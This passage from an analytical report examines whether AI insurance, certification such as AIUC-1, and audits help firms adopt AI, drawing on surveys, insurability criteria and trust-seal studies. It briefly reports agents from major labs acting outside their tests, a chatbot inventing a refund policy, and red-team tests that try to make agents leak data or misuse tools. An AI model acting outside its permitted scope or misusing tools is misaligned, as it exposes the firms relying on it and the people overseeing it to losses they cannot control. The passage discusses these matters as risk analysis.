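AIUC, where Trout works, has gone further and estimated that $200 billion of US output depends on insurers. It scaled an International Monetary Fund forecast by an assumed change in an index of AI readiness. It didn't measure the effect of insurance, for example by comparing insured firms with uninsured ones or estimating how many projects went ahead because someone bought a policy. Halving the assumed change would cut the estimate to about $100 billion, and assuming that insurance has no effect on readiness would cut it to zero. Because the estimate assumes that insurance raises readiness, it isn't evidence of that effect, and is best read as an illustration of how much might be at stake if AIUC is right.

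### What firms did while the doubts remained

AI use among EU firms with ten or more employees rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, as The Sofia Globe reported in *Eurostat: Close to 9% of businesses in Bulgaria use AI* (2025). Part of the last increase came from Eurostat counting eight AI technologies in 2025 instead of seven. Among firms that had considered AI but not adopted it, the share citing legal doubt hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, going from 52.5% to 53.6%, while the share citing data protection worries rose from 48.8% to 52.7%. Adoption evidently rose without those worries fading first. But the firms that remain without AI each year may be the more worried ones, so the worries may still hold back adoption.

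American trends are harder to read because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", and it now asks about the much broader "any business function". A working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, described by TechInformed, used the Census data for a better test, comparing firms' plans with what they later did. In late 2025 just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and by the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were. In 2023, by contrast, firms overestimated how fast use would grow.

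Insurers were adding AI exclusions during this period, yet AI use did not fall short of firms' plans. This is weak evidence against the claim that lost cover was stopping planned projects on a large scale. It is weak because most current policies are still understood to cover AI, as Allen acknowledges in a CSIS report, so few firms had yet lost cover. Also, a firm that dropped an ambitious agent but kept a chatbot would still count as a user.

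AI adoption may also have less room to grow among big employers than the headline figure suggests. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census figure of 18% of firms with an Atlanta Fed survey in which firms employing 78% of workers used AI. Weighting by employment explains part of the difference, because it gives large firms more influence. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports an employment-weighted figure of 32% from the Census data, so the rest must come from differences in the questions and in who answered. If the higher figure is nearer the truth, most American employees already work somewhere that uses AI, and assurance can do little to encourage first adoption in those workplaces.

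An experiment in the ECB survey gives better evidence of what makes firms invest. The researchers asked firms to guess what share of similar competitors had invested in AI, and the average guess was about 18 percentage points too low. They then told a random half of the firms the true share. Compared with the others, these firms raised the share of their investment they planned to spend on AI by nearly 2 percentage points. The average planned share was 9%, so learning how many competitors had invested had a sizeable effect on firms, at least on their plans.

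Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fear of missing out may be a factor. This fits the rival view that firms adopt AI because others do, with or without assurance. The trial assigned firms at random, and advocates of insurance lack a study that does the same for their claim. A researcher could tell a randomly chosen half of a sample that affordable cover for AI errors exists and see whether their plans change.

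### Does consequential deployment look different?

Much of the AI use counted in these surveys is narrow. Bonney and colleagues find that 57% of the American firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing is the most common, at 52% of users, while production, distribution and sourcing are among the least common. Among firms whose employees use generative AI, 85% report that employees use it for writing or editing.

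Handing work over to AI is much rarer than using it. According to the NC Department of Commerce, 10.1% of US firms that use AI had used it to replace an employee's task. Since 17.9% of firms use AI, that is about 1.8% of all firms, and most of them had replaced only a few tasks. The retailer with the refund agent would belong to this group, and would be unusual among retailers, only about 14% of which use AI at all.

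We would expect this pattern if fear of large losses keeps firms from using AI for consequential work, but we would also expect it with any young technology, since firms tend to start with tasks that are easy to hand over. The answers also date from the winter of 2025–26, which is a long time ago for AI agents.

Europe shows a similar gap between trying AI and relying on it. Around 70% of firms surveyed by the ECB use AI, but only 7% describe their use as significant. Large firms are far more likely than micro firms to use it (87% against 60%), yet significant use is about 7% to 8% in every size class. Money and technical staff seem to help firms start using AI more than they help them use it significantly. The gap might narrow without help from insurers. According to the ECB (2026), firms already making significant use of AI plan to put 20% of their investment into it and moderate users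 plan 11%, while nearly half of the firms that weren't using AI in 2025 planned to invest in it in 2026.

Firms' reasons for holding back vary with size and sector. Large firms said AI isn't useful in 8% of their answers, against 20% for small and medium-sized firms, but cited data, privacy and ethical concerns more often, in 23% of answers against 16%. Sectors differ more sharply. In information technology and research, where 28% of firms make significant use of AI, 23% of answers cited distrust of AI's results and 26% cited data and ethical concerns. In accommodation and transport, where use is much lower, 9% cited distrust. The ECB did not ask significant users this question, and few firms in information technology and research use no AI, so most of the answers from that sector came from firms explaining why they don't use AI more.

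I think this is the best support in the official surveys for the narrower version of the claim. Firms in low-use sectors mostly lack skills or see no need for AI, and an audit won't change that. Firms with more experience of AI are more likely to doubt whether they can trust it with more, and credible outside testing could reduce that doubt. Finance would be a good place to check this because errors there are expensive, but the Eurostat figures and the ECB sample both exclude financial firms. The American data include them, and 33.9% of finance and insurance firms were using AI in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms. High stakes have not kept that industry away from AI, though the figure does not distinguish a bank that uses it to draft marketing emails from one that lets it approve loans.

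## Can AI risks be insured, and what cover can firms buy?

Insurance can reassure a nervous firm only if an insurer will sell it. The industry judges whether a new kind of risk suits private insurance using nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. Five concern whether insurers can price the risk, two concern the terms that buyers and sellers can agree on, and two concern law and public values.

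The Geneva Association (2025) applied the nine insurability criteria to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. For each criterion, it judged whether generative AI poses minimal challenges, poses some challenges, or violates insurability under traditional insurance models, and it found violations on three.

| Criterion | What insurers want | What the association found for generative AI | Violation? |
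|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses happen by chance, at a rate insurers can estimate | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random | No |
| Maximum possible loss | The insurer can afford the worst case | Faulty or malicious code could disrupt services on a huge scale | Yes |
| Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | Fines and misinformation could make typical losses high | Yes |
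| Loss frequency | Losses are common enough to learn from | Data are scarce now but should accumulate in the medium term | No |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify how firms manage their AI | Yes |
| Adequate premiums | The price covers losses and customers can afford it | Uncertainty pushes up the price, which hurts small firms most | No |
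| Acceptable limits | The policy pays enough to be worth buying | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits | No |
| Public policy | The cover is consistent with society's values | Harmful or biased content may not be | No |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is reasonably settled | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing | No |

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), the association's summary of the research, singles out the same three. Allen's CSIS report lists loss frequency instead of average loss in its key judgments, but this is a slip, since its detailed discussion names the right three.

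The association calls its ratings inherently subjective, and insurers may still be able to sell a policy despite a violation. They can work around all three. A $1 million limit caps both the average and the largest loss on a single policy, and an insurer can learn some of what the customer already knows through an inspection. But a low limit leaves the customer exposed to the losses it fears most, and somebody has to pay for the inspection.

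The association considers older, narrower AI, such as document classifiers, fairly insurable because its job is fixed and its errors are predictable. The retailer's refund agent also has a fixed job, but it runs on a general-purpose model. Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine points out in the association's report that such a model can respond to a wide range of queries even when a firm uses it for one task. An insurer therefore can't list everything that might go wrong.

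### A thousand policies and one model

A limit on each policy does not prevent many customers from claiming at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit, and every customer has a 2% chance of claiming the full amount in a given year. Claims will average $20 million a year. If the insurer charges 1.5 times the expected loss, as in the earlier examples, each policy costs $30,000 and the insurer collects $30 million.

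If the failures are independent, the insurer will usually receive between 11 and 29 claims a year. In about one year in 80, it will receive more than 30 and pay out more than it collected. With another $10 million in reserve, it would run short less than once in 10,000 years.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers rely on the same AI model, and the 2% is the annual chance of a defect that makes every agent fail at once. Claims still average $20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $1 billion in the other. It would need 33 years of premiums to cover that loss, and the defect could appear in the first year.

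The insurer therefore needs nearly $1 billion in reserve from investors, who could lose all of it. If they want an extra 5% a year for taking that risk, the reserve costs about $50 million a year, or $50,000 per policy. With $20,000 for expected claims, the price of a policy rises from $30,000 to $70,000, although no customer's own risk has changed.

Even a small shared risk can cause large losses. If only a tenth of each customer's risk came from the common model, the $1 billion loss would still occur about once in 500 years, and an insurer that ignored it could appear financially sound for decades. Spreading the customers evenly over three models would cut the largest loss from a single model failure to about $333 million but make such failures roughly three times as frequent. Three is a realistic number because three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout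 and colleagues.

Real failures would be less tidy. A retailer with a daily cap on refunds would lose less than one without, so 1,000 full claims is a worst case. Even so, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that arise from failures at the model provider. That protects the insurer, but it leaves the retailer without cover for a fault it can neither inspect nor prevent. The two sides would also need detailed logs to establish whether the model or the retailer's own set-up was to blame. (Governments could instead promise to pay the largest shared losses, as they have for terrorism and nuclear accidents.)

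### The missing loss record

To price cover, an insurer wants a long record of similar firms, their claims and the sums paid. The record for AI is short and mostly concerns losses unlike those of firms that merely deploy it. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reported in October on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits. Deepfakes and copyright disputes were prominent, and such firms barely appeared.

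Deployers may seldom suffer serious losses, which would make them cheap to insure, or their losses may seldom reach the news or the courts. *Visible to the Court* (2026), which compares a database of AI incidents with US federal court opinions, gives some support to the second explanation. About 26% of the incidents concerned AI safety, failures and limitations, a category with no clear counterpart in the opinions. Discrimination and unequal performance made up about 15% of incidents, but similar topics made up under 5% of opinions. A retailer whose AI agent overpays its customers might not appear in either record, because it has little reason to publicise the mistake and may have nobody to sue.

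Insurance professionals do report such losses. In a survey covered in Business Insurance's *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*, one in five insurance respondents said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year. Snape (2026), in *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*, reports that underwriters of lawyers' professional liability policies are seeing losses rise as lawyers adopt AI. These are impressions, not claim counts, but they suggest that some deployers' losses are recorded as ordinary claims without being labelled as AI-related.

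Allen cites a more dramatic figure from Testudo, a start-up that sells insurance against AI lawsuits. Cumulative American lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But a cumulative total can't fall, and this one began when few firms used the technology. Insurers also need to know how many claims to expect per insured firm, which the total doesn't show.

Allen also argues that insurers have no stable average loss to work from. According to the CSIS report, the same failure, an AI system confidently producing false content, has cost anything from 812 Canadian dollars to $1.5 billion, but the report's cases are too different to support this comparison. The smallest loss came from an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. The engineering firm Arup lost $25 million to criminals who used a deepfake. Another figure, $110 million, is the amount sought in a defamation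 claim against Google, not an award. The $1.5 billion was Anthropic's copyright settlement, which S&P Global describes as arising from pirated books.

Only the Air Canada case looks much like the retailer's refund agent. An insurer that covered only customer-service agents would face a much narrower range of losses than the CSIS list suggests, but it would also have fewer past cases to learn from. AI losses are hard to sort into comparable groups. Tufts Now reports that an MIT repository has classified more than 1,700 different AI risks.

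Waiting for more claims may help less than it did in other kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so a three-year-old claim would concern a very different product. They propose replacing part of the loss record with test results. An insurer would run the retailer's agent through thousands of difficult refund requests and base the price partly on its score. This seems sensible for common errors but, as with an audit, less useful for the rare $20 million failure.

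Insurers would first have to find out who uses AI and for what. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature". The Lloyd's Market Association, which ran the first survey in mid-2025 with 144 people in the market, said that most answers reflected opinions rather than data because insurers collect little information about customers' use of AI.

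### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Most cover for AI is still silent, meaning that policies do not mention the risk. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, such policies held more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They found that insurers expressly cover some losses and exclude others, and that it is unclear whether older policies cover a third group.

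In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 60% of medium-sized and larger firms believed their existing insurance covered generative AI. If that belief is common, a lack of cover can't be what stops those firms from deploying it. But they may have to pay for some losses themselves, since insurance fully covered just over half of the AI losses in the Business Insurance survey.

Insurers began withdrawing AI cover by changing their standard wording. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes policy language that many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in 2025. Its exclusion for general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to outsiders, became available on 1 January 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. If a human clerk at the retailer gave a customer false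 information and the customer's lawyer wrote that a chatbot did it, the insurer could try to refuse the claim based on that allegation.

According to Allen, more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. These figures count filings and approvals, not policies. An exclusion affects the retailer only if the insurer files the wording where the state requires it, the regulator accepts it, and the insurer then adds it to the retailer's own policy, usually at renewal. Some insurers file exclusions without adding them to policies. AIG, for example, filed one but says it has no current plans to use it.

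More exclusions have since reached actual policies. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reported in mid-November that they were spreading through general liability and professional liability cover, and that most of brokers' clients had not checked for them. A firm that doesn't know about an exclusion won't be more cautious because of it, even though an uncovered accident may ruin the firm. Exclusions should therefore slow deployment mainly at firms whose brokers or lawyers read the policy, and at suppliers whose customers ask for proof of cover.

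Some insurers set a lower limit for AI losses instead of excluding them entirely. A retailer's $10 million policy might pay at most $500,000 for a loss involving AI. Both approaches let an insurer avoid a risk it hasn't studied. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model, underwrite or price AI risks. But a blanket exclusion applies equally to a retailer that tests its AI agent every week and one that never does, so insurance gives neither a reason to take more care.

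Allen uses a chart to illustrate insurers' retreat from AI cover. It sets 14 kinds of AI loss against eight types of business policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But the underlying analysis comes from Aon material published in 2023, before the new exclusions existed, so it can't show the later retreat. Many of the gaps are also normal because each policy is meant to cover different risks. Employment cover, for example, isn't meant to pay for a product recall.

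### Why agents are a special problem

ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents. Later that summer, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had acted outside tests, cyber insurers began reviewing their policy wording. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that most were clarifying how existing cover applies rather than adding exclusions. QBE, for instance, says its cyber policies still pay when AI leads to a conventional cyber incident.

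Cyber insurers seem more willing than general liability insurers to keep AI in their policies. One likely reason is that customers buy cyber cover because they worry about technology failing, so a policy that excluded AI would soon be hard to sell. Another likely reason is that cyber insurers already ask about customers' systems. Beazley's underwriters, for example, now require customers to answer structured questions about AI governance to get cover.

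But a typical cyber policy pays after a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent can cause a large loss without one. If the retailer's refund agent pays too many customers, there is no intruder and perhaps no unauthorised access, because the retailer gave it permission to pay them. Executives told Claims Journal that insurers were discussing targeted exclusions for costly decisions by agents working as designed, and for failures of one model that hit many customers at once.

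The retailer's other policies may not fill the gap. According to the Geneva Association's version of the Aon analysis, the loss of financial assets requires a separate crime policy, and a crime policy may not cover a mistake that involved no theft. This gap has little to do with the new AI exclusions, since a business that wants cover for its agent's bad decisions would probably have had to buy something new even without them.

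### What a firm can buy

A small market has grown up to sell such cover. The table compares five of the sellers.

| Seller | When the cover pays | Reported limit | Conditions and customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure, since 2018) | A model's measured performance falls below an agreed level | No separate figure | Experts examine the model first, and its error rate helps set the price |
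| Armilla (2025) | An AI model underperforms and the customer faces legal costs or damages | Up to $25 million | The model must undergo continuing quality assessments |
| Testudo (January 2026) | Someone brings a claim over generative AI during the policy period | No separate figure | Middle-sized and large firms that deploy generative AI |
| AIUC | An AI agent causes a loss that the policy covers | Up to $50 million | AIUC also certifies agents against its own standard, AIUC-1 |
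| CFC (June 2026) | The underlying policy applies, with AI expressly included | Presumably that of the underlying policy | AI wording in seven existing product lines |

Unlike an ordinary liability policy, Munich Re's cover pays when an AI system makes more errors than agreed, even if nobody sues. Suppose the retailer's agent decides 100,000 refund requests a year, with an agreed error limit of 2%. At the end of the year, reviewers check a sample and find an error rate of 5%. The extra three percentage points represent 3,000 bad decisions. If the contract values each at $50, Munich Re pays $150,000. The retailer does not have to prove why the agent got worse.

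This trigger's weakness is that it counts mistakes regardless of their size. An agent that decides 99% of requests correctly could still approve a fraudulent batch worth millions, and the policy would pay nothing because the error rate stayed below 2%. The contract must also define a wrong refund precisely enough to prevent disputes at the end of the year. This kind of guarantee suits tools that make many similar decisions, such as an AI mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated and now insures.

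Testudo's policy would do little to cover the retailer's overpaid refunds, because it pays for claims brought by others, such as customers whose bank details were leaked. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* explains that strict liability, which requires payment regardless of fault, does not generally apply to deployers. Deployers can still face claims for failing to take reasonable care, making misleading statements or breaking regulations. Armilla's policy also mainly covers legal costs, damages and liabilities, so it may not cover the overpaid refunds either.

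Insurers have also added AI to some existing policies. In October 2024, AXA XL launched an addition to its cyber insurance that covers contaminated training data, infringement of usage rights and violations of the EU's AI Act. It mainly serves firms that develop or run their own generative models and may not cover a firm that uses a service such as ChatGPT, as most small retailers do. The insurer Coalition announced in December 2025 that its cyber policies would cover deepfakes that damage a firm's reputation, according to IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*. In China, the state-controlled insurer PICC is testing cover for AI-generated content that infringes copyright or portrait rights or harms someone's reputation.

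New sellers are still entering the market. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported that the San Francisco start-up Harbor raised $10 million in October 2026. Harbor plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions before they happen and back the remaining risk with its own money. If the monitoring works, it would address information asymmetry more directly than an annual questionnaire. But $10 million, some of which must pay staff, is small compared with the losses that many customers could incur.

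The limits now look adequate for many firms. Armilla offers up to $25 million, which is more than the $20 million loss in the earlier example of a large retailer. Allen reports that specialist AI policies have maximum limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, which is far too little for a major AI developer but would cover most of what a mid-sized business could lose. However, an insurer may offer a new customer much less than its advertised maximum.

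There is little evidence of sales. CSIS names one AIUC customer, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs, but neither CSIS nor the Geneva Association gives premiums collected, policies sold or claims paid for any of the five products. Market forecasts don't show current sales, and they differ widely. The Geneva Association cites a Deloitte prediction that AI insurance will be a $4.7 billion global market by 2032. AIUC's chief executive forecasts $500 billion by 2030 for AI agents alone, more than a hundred times as much.

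Without claims records, buyers can't see how often Armilla or AIUC has paid claims, how quickly it paid, or how many it refused. A policy that has never paid a claim may still be sound, but it gives a sceptical manager less reason to approve a risky deployment.

Demand will also depend on price. In the Geneva Association's survey, more than 70% of medium-sized and larger firms said they would pay at least 10% more for AI cover, but fewer than 40% of the smallest firms said the same. The association called the overall willingness to pay surprisingly high and advised caution. Firms that had already suffered severe AI failures wanted cover more than others did, which is consistent with adverse selection.

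Asaka reports that demand for AI insurance in Japan remains limited, and that some firms may avoid high-risk uses of generative AI even when insurance is available, because they would rather see what their peers do first. This counts against the claim that insurance speeds adoption. It is one insurance manager's impression, but it deserves some weight because an insurer has an incentive to say that cover would persuade such firms.

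### Are the worries exaggerated?

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that fears that AI risks can't be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that existing policies already cover much AI liability without mentioning AI, and that explicit AI cover has begun to appear. They expect AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from a small start to a market they now value at $16.6 billion in the United States alone. They want courts to consider that growth when deciding who should pay for AI harm.

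That figure for the cyber market is hard to reconcile with Munich Re's estimate, cited by Claims Journal, of nearly $15 billion worldwide last year. The two figures must measure different things. By either one, insurers built a large business from a risk they once found baffling, so the comparison with AI is somewhat persuasive.

Allen first replies that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and that firms deploying AI can't wait that long. This seems too pessimistic about the pace. AXA XL, Armilla, Testudo and CFC all introduced AI cover between October 2024 and June 2026, and they could borrow contracts and sales channels from cyber insurance. But insurers can sell cover without being able to price it well, and agents change so quickly that insurers have less time to learn from each year's claims.

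The second reply is that AI losses can spread through a shared model, whereas a breach at one company does not automatically reach others with the same software. Allen overstates the contrast. The CSIS report itself compares a model failure to the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which ordinary software failed at many companies at once. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by CyberCube, which sells risk models to insurers, also treats single points of failure as a source of linked losses in cyber insurance. Cyber insurers have grown despite this problem. AI probably makes it worse because most deployments rely on three providers, but the difference is one of degree.

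Abraham and Sharkey's most persuasive recommendation is to analyse AI liability in separate categories. Liability for a physical injury need not raise the same difficulties as liability for a copied book. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*, when AI causes bodily injury or property damage, courts typically ask whether the firm took reasonable care in deploying and supervising it. An insurer of warehouses or medical devices can draw on decades of cases about reasonable care.

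Financial losses are harder to insure. The same article describes disputes over whether the model developer, the data provider, the company that installed the system or its user caused the loss. The retailer's overpaid refunds are its own loss, so an argument about liability insurance does not apply to them. Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about most AI liability, firms could still struggle to insure against losses from an agent that misspends their money.

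## Do certificates, audits and safety records win customers for AI products?

A retailer that struggles to insure a refund agent can still ask the vendor for proof that the agent works safely. The retailer's security team might send the vendor a long questionnaire about data storage, testing and human oversight, and the vendor might return it with a certificate and an auditor's report. The team would then check that the certificate is current and covers that agent, and the lawyers would add a clause requiring the vendor to stay certified. A certificate could win the sale by shortening this exchange, or by getting the vendor onto a shortlist it would otherwise have missed.

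Buyers can already look up some of this information in a public registry of technology providers run by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in June that the registry would include AIUC-1, AIUC's certificate for AI agents. A provider's entry can show its certificates and its answers to a standard set of yes-or-no questions, so the buyer may be able to send a shorter questionnaire.

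### What the certificate covers

AIUC launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate and contributes to the standard, counts 51 requirements in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. For example, a vendor must log what its agent does, tell users they are dealing with an AI, and have guardrails against the agent's use in cyber-attacks, according to *What is AIUC-1*, a guide by the consultancy CompliancePoint.

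The vendor first chooses which agent to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and helps close them. It then runs tests that try to make the agent invent facts, leak data or misuse its tools. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC approved, reviews the evidence separately, and AIUC issues the certificate. The process usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. AIUC repeats the tests every quarter, and an auditor returns every year.

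The quarterly tests are useful because vendors keep changing their agents. Without them, a vendor that swapped the underlying model in March could keep showing customers its January results until the following winter. But the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, and he advises buyers to ask for the latest retest as well.

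Two more general credentials often appear in the same sales. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. SOC 2 is an independent accountant's report on a company's controls over its information systems. The American accountants' body, the AICPA, sets the SOC 2 criteria. Umesh (2026) reports in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* that the AICPA opened a consultation in October on revising them.

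| | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | One agent's behaviour and the safeguards around it | The company's system for managing AI | The company's controls over its information systems |
| Who assesses | AIUC runs the tests, and an auditor that AIUC approved reviews the evidence | An accredited certification body | A licensed independent accountant |
| How often | Tests every quarter, audit every year | Certificate lasts three years, with yearly checks | Each report covers a single date or a past period |
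| What the retailer learns about its refund agent | How it stood up to a set of attacks | Whether the vendor has a process for handling its risks | Whether the vendor looks after its systems and data in general |

The details in the ISO column come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. A vendor whose agent pays out too many refunds could still pass an ISO 42001 audit if the vendor had a sound procedure for finding and handling the problem. This is why some vendors get all three. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that Fieldguide, a software company, added AIUC-1 to its ISO 42001 certificate and SOC 2 report.

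In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, according to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a combination of SOC 2 and AIUC-1. Many corporate buyers already ask for SOC 2, so the partnership could introduce them to AIUC-1 even if they don't ask for it.

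Vendors publicise how many tests their agents underwent. ElevenLabs reports 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, and KPMG (2026), the accounting firm, reports more than 900 for an internal system. Neither announcement gives the number of failures. If an agent passed all 5,835 tests, and the tests were a fair sample of the retailer's requests, the retailer could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.05%, or 50 errors in 100,000 refund decisions. With 900 passes, the limit would be about 330 errors. The tests are deliberately harder than ordinary requests, so the real error rate could be lower. But they cover many kinds of failure, and only a fraction of them may concern wrongful payments.

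In February 2026 ElevenLabs became the first company with an insurance policy for AI voice agents based on AIUC-1. The test results gave insurers a basis for estimating how often the agents might fail. ElevenLabs says that agents built on its platform begin as much as 75% of the way to their own certificate, and that one customer certified its property-inquiry agent in four weeks. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use existing audit reports to speed up their own assessments. A retailer could then use one audit to save time both when approving the vendor and when applying for cover.

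### Testimonials and sales

The list of certificate holders has grown. UiPath (2026), which sells automation software, announced its certificate in March, and Intercom, which sells customer-service agents, has one too. KPMG also lists the legal-AI company Harvey and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable as holders. These companies evidently think the certificate is worth a few weeks' work. They may be right, but these announcements include no reports of higher sales or faster contracts.

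ElevenLabs comes closest to linking certification with sales. Its co-founder says that business adoption of its agents is accelerating and that certification will help companies deploy them with confidence. But the same announcement reports that more than three million ElevenLabs agents have been deployed and that employees at over 75% of Fortune 500 companies use the company's technology. ElevenLabs won most of that business before it had the insurance policy. KPMG has a different interest in certification because it sells assurance to other firms. AIUC's co-founder describes KPMG's certification as opening the door to "a broader assurance relationship".

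Investors are betting on future demand for AI certificates. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC has raised $40 million on the premise that a lack of trust, more than a lack of capability, holds back AI adoption. When AIUC's certificate was new, Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, asked some start-up founders about the company's plan, and their answers ranged from optimism to cynicism about a "new racket".

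The cynics reasonably argue that a certificate can win a vendor sales without speeding adoption. Suppose ten vendors want to sell the retailer a refund agent and only one has a certificate. That vendor may win the contract, but it takes the sale from a rival. The other nine then have a reason to get certificates too, and once they do, all ten are paying for audits and none has an advantage. The retailer may still be better off if the tests exposed some bad agents. But even good sales figures from certified vendors would not establish that certificates speed adoption.

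Vendors could at least measure the time certification saves. ElevenLabs and UiPath know how many days their deals took before and after they were certified. Because vendors earned their certificates in different months, a researcher could compare the change in deal time at newly certified vendors with the change at vendors still awaiting certification. This would control for any general speed-up in AI sales.

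Evidence that business buyers choose AI models for their safety is also thin. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 600 American IT decision-makers for a 2024 report on business use of generative AI. As reasons for switching models, 46% cited security and safety, 44% price and 42% performance. The three reasons scored almost the same, which is weak evidence that safety decides the purchase. The security and safety category also combines worries about leaked data with worries about how the model behaves. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which promotes itself partly on safety.

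### What certificates did in other markets

ISO 9001, an older quality management standard that researchers have studied for longer, is a good comparison for ISO 42001 because both certify a company's procedures instead of its product. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California. They used each company's recorded characteristics to estimate how likely it was to adopt the standard, then compared adopters with similar non-adopters.

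The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. An earlier version of *Quality Management and Job Quality* reports that, among the survivors, adopters also had faster growth in sales, employment and pay. This is much better evidence than a testimonial, but matching can only account for what the researchers can see. For example, a company with an ambitious manager might both seek a certificate and grow quickly. Some of the extra sales probably came from competitors. Injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not fall.

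A randomised trial avoids the problem of the ambitious manager. *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) analysed an experiment that randomly assigned whether shoppers at an online store saw an assurance seal. The paper found strong evidence, across 9,098 shopping sessions, that the seal made a purchase more likely. A large provider of seals ran the experiment and had an interest in the result, but random assignment leaves less room for bias than a customer survey would.

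Özpolat and Jank, in *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals*, found that seals increased purchases more for small retailers and among new shoppers, who had less other information about the seller. Displaying more than two seals could reduce purchases. If AI buyers behave similarly, an unknown start-up will gain more from AIUC-1 than Microsoft would. But a corporate buyer can read the audit report and negotiate over it, which a shopper at a checkout does not do. The store's experiment also could not show whether the extra customers would otherwise have bought the same goods elsewhere.

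Labels for AI systems may have a weaker effect on first use. In the delegation experiment by Erlei and colleagues, labels mostly steered people toward better systems without significantly changing how often they used AI.

Redirecting customers to certified products is valuable only if those products are better, and in one well-known case they were worse. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier. Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems signed up for sites with new email addresses to count the resulting junk mail, and installed downloads to look for spyware.

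| Websites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a seal from the stricter certifier BBBOnLine | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Edelman reasons that a seal should raise a customer's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe's seal failed this test, since about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had one, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. The likely reason is adverse selection, because a dubious site gains more from a seal and TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. TRUSTe also charged applicants up to $7,999 a year and reportedly revoked only two certificates in its first ten years.

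Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, because complex sites have more ways to fail an automated test and may also be more likely to buy a seal. The TRUSTe sites still did worse. A more serious objection is that SiteAdvisor measured things that TRUSTe never promised. TRUSTe set no limit on how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow every rule and still count as untrustworthy. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the finding, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Those changes may have been improvements, but they did not make certified sites safer than the rest by Edelman's measure.

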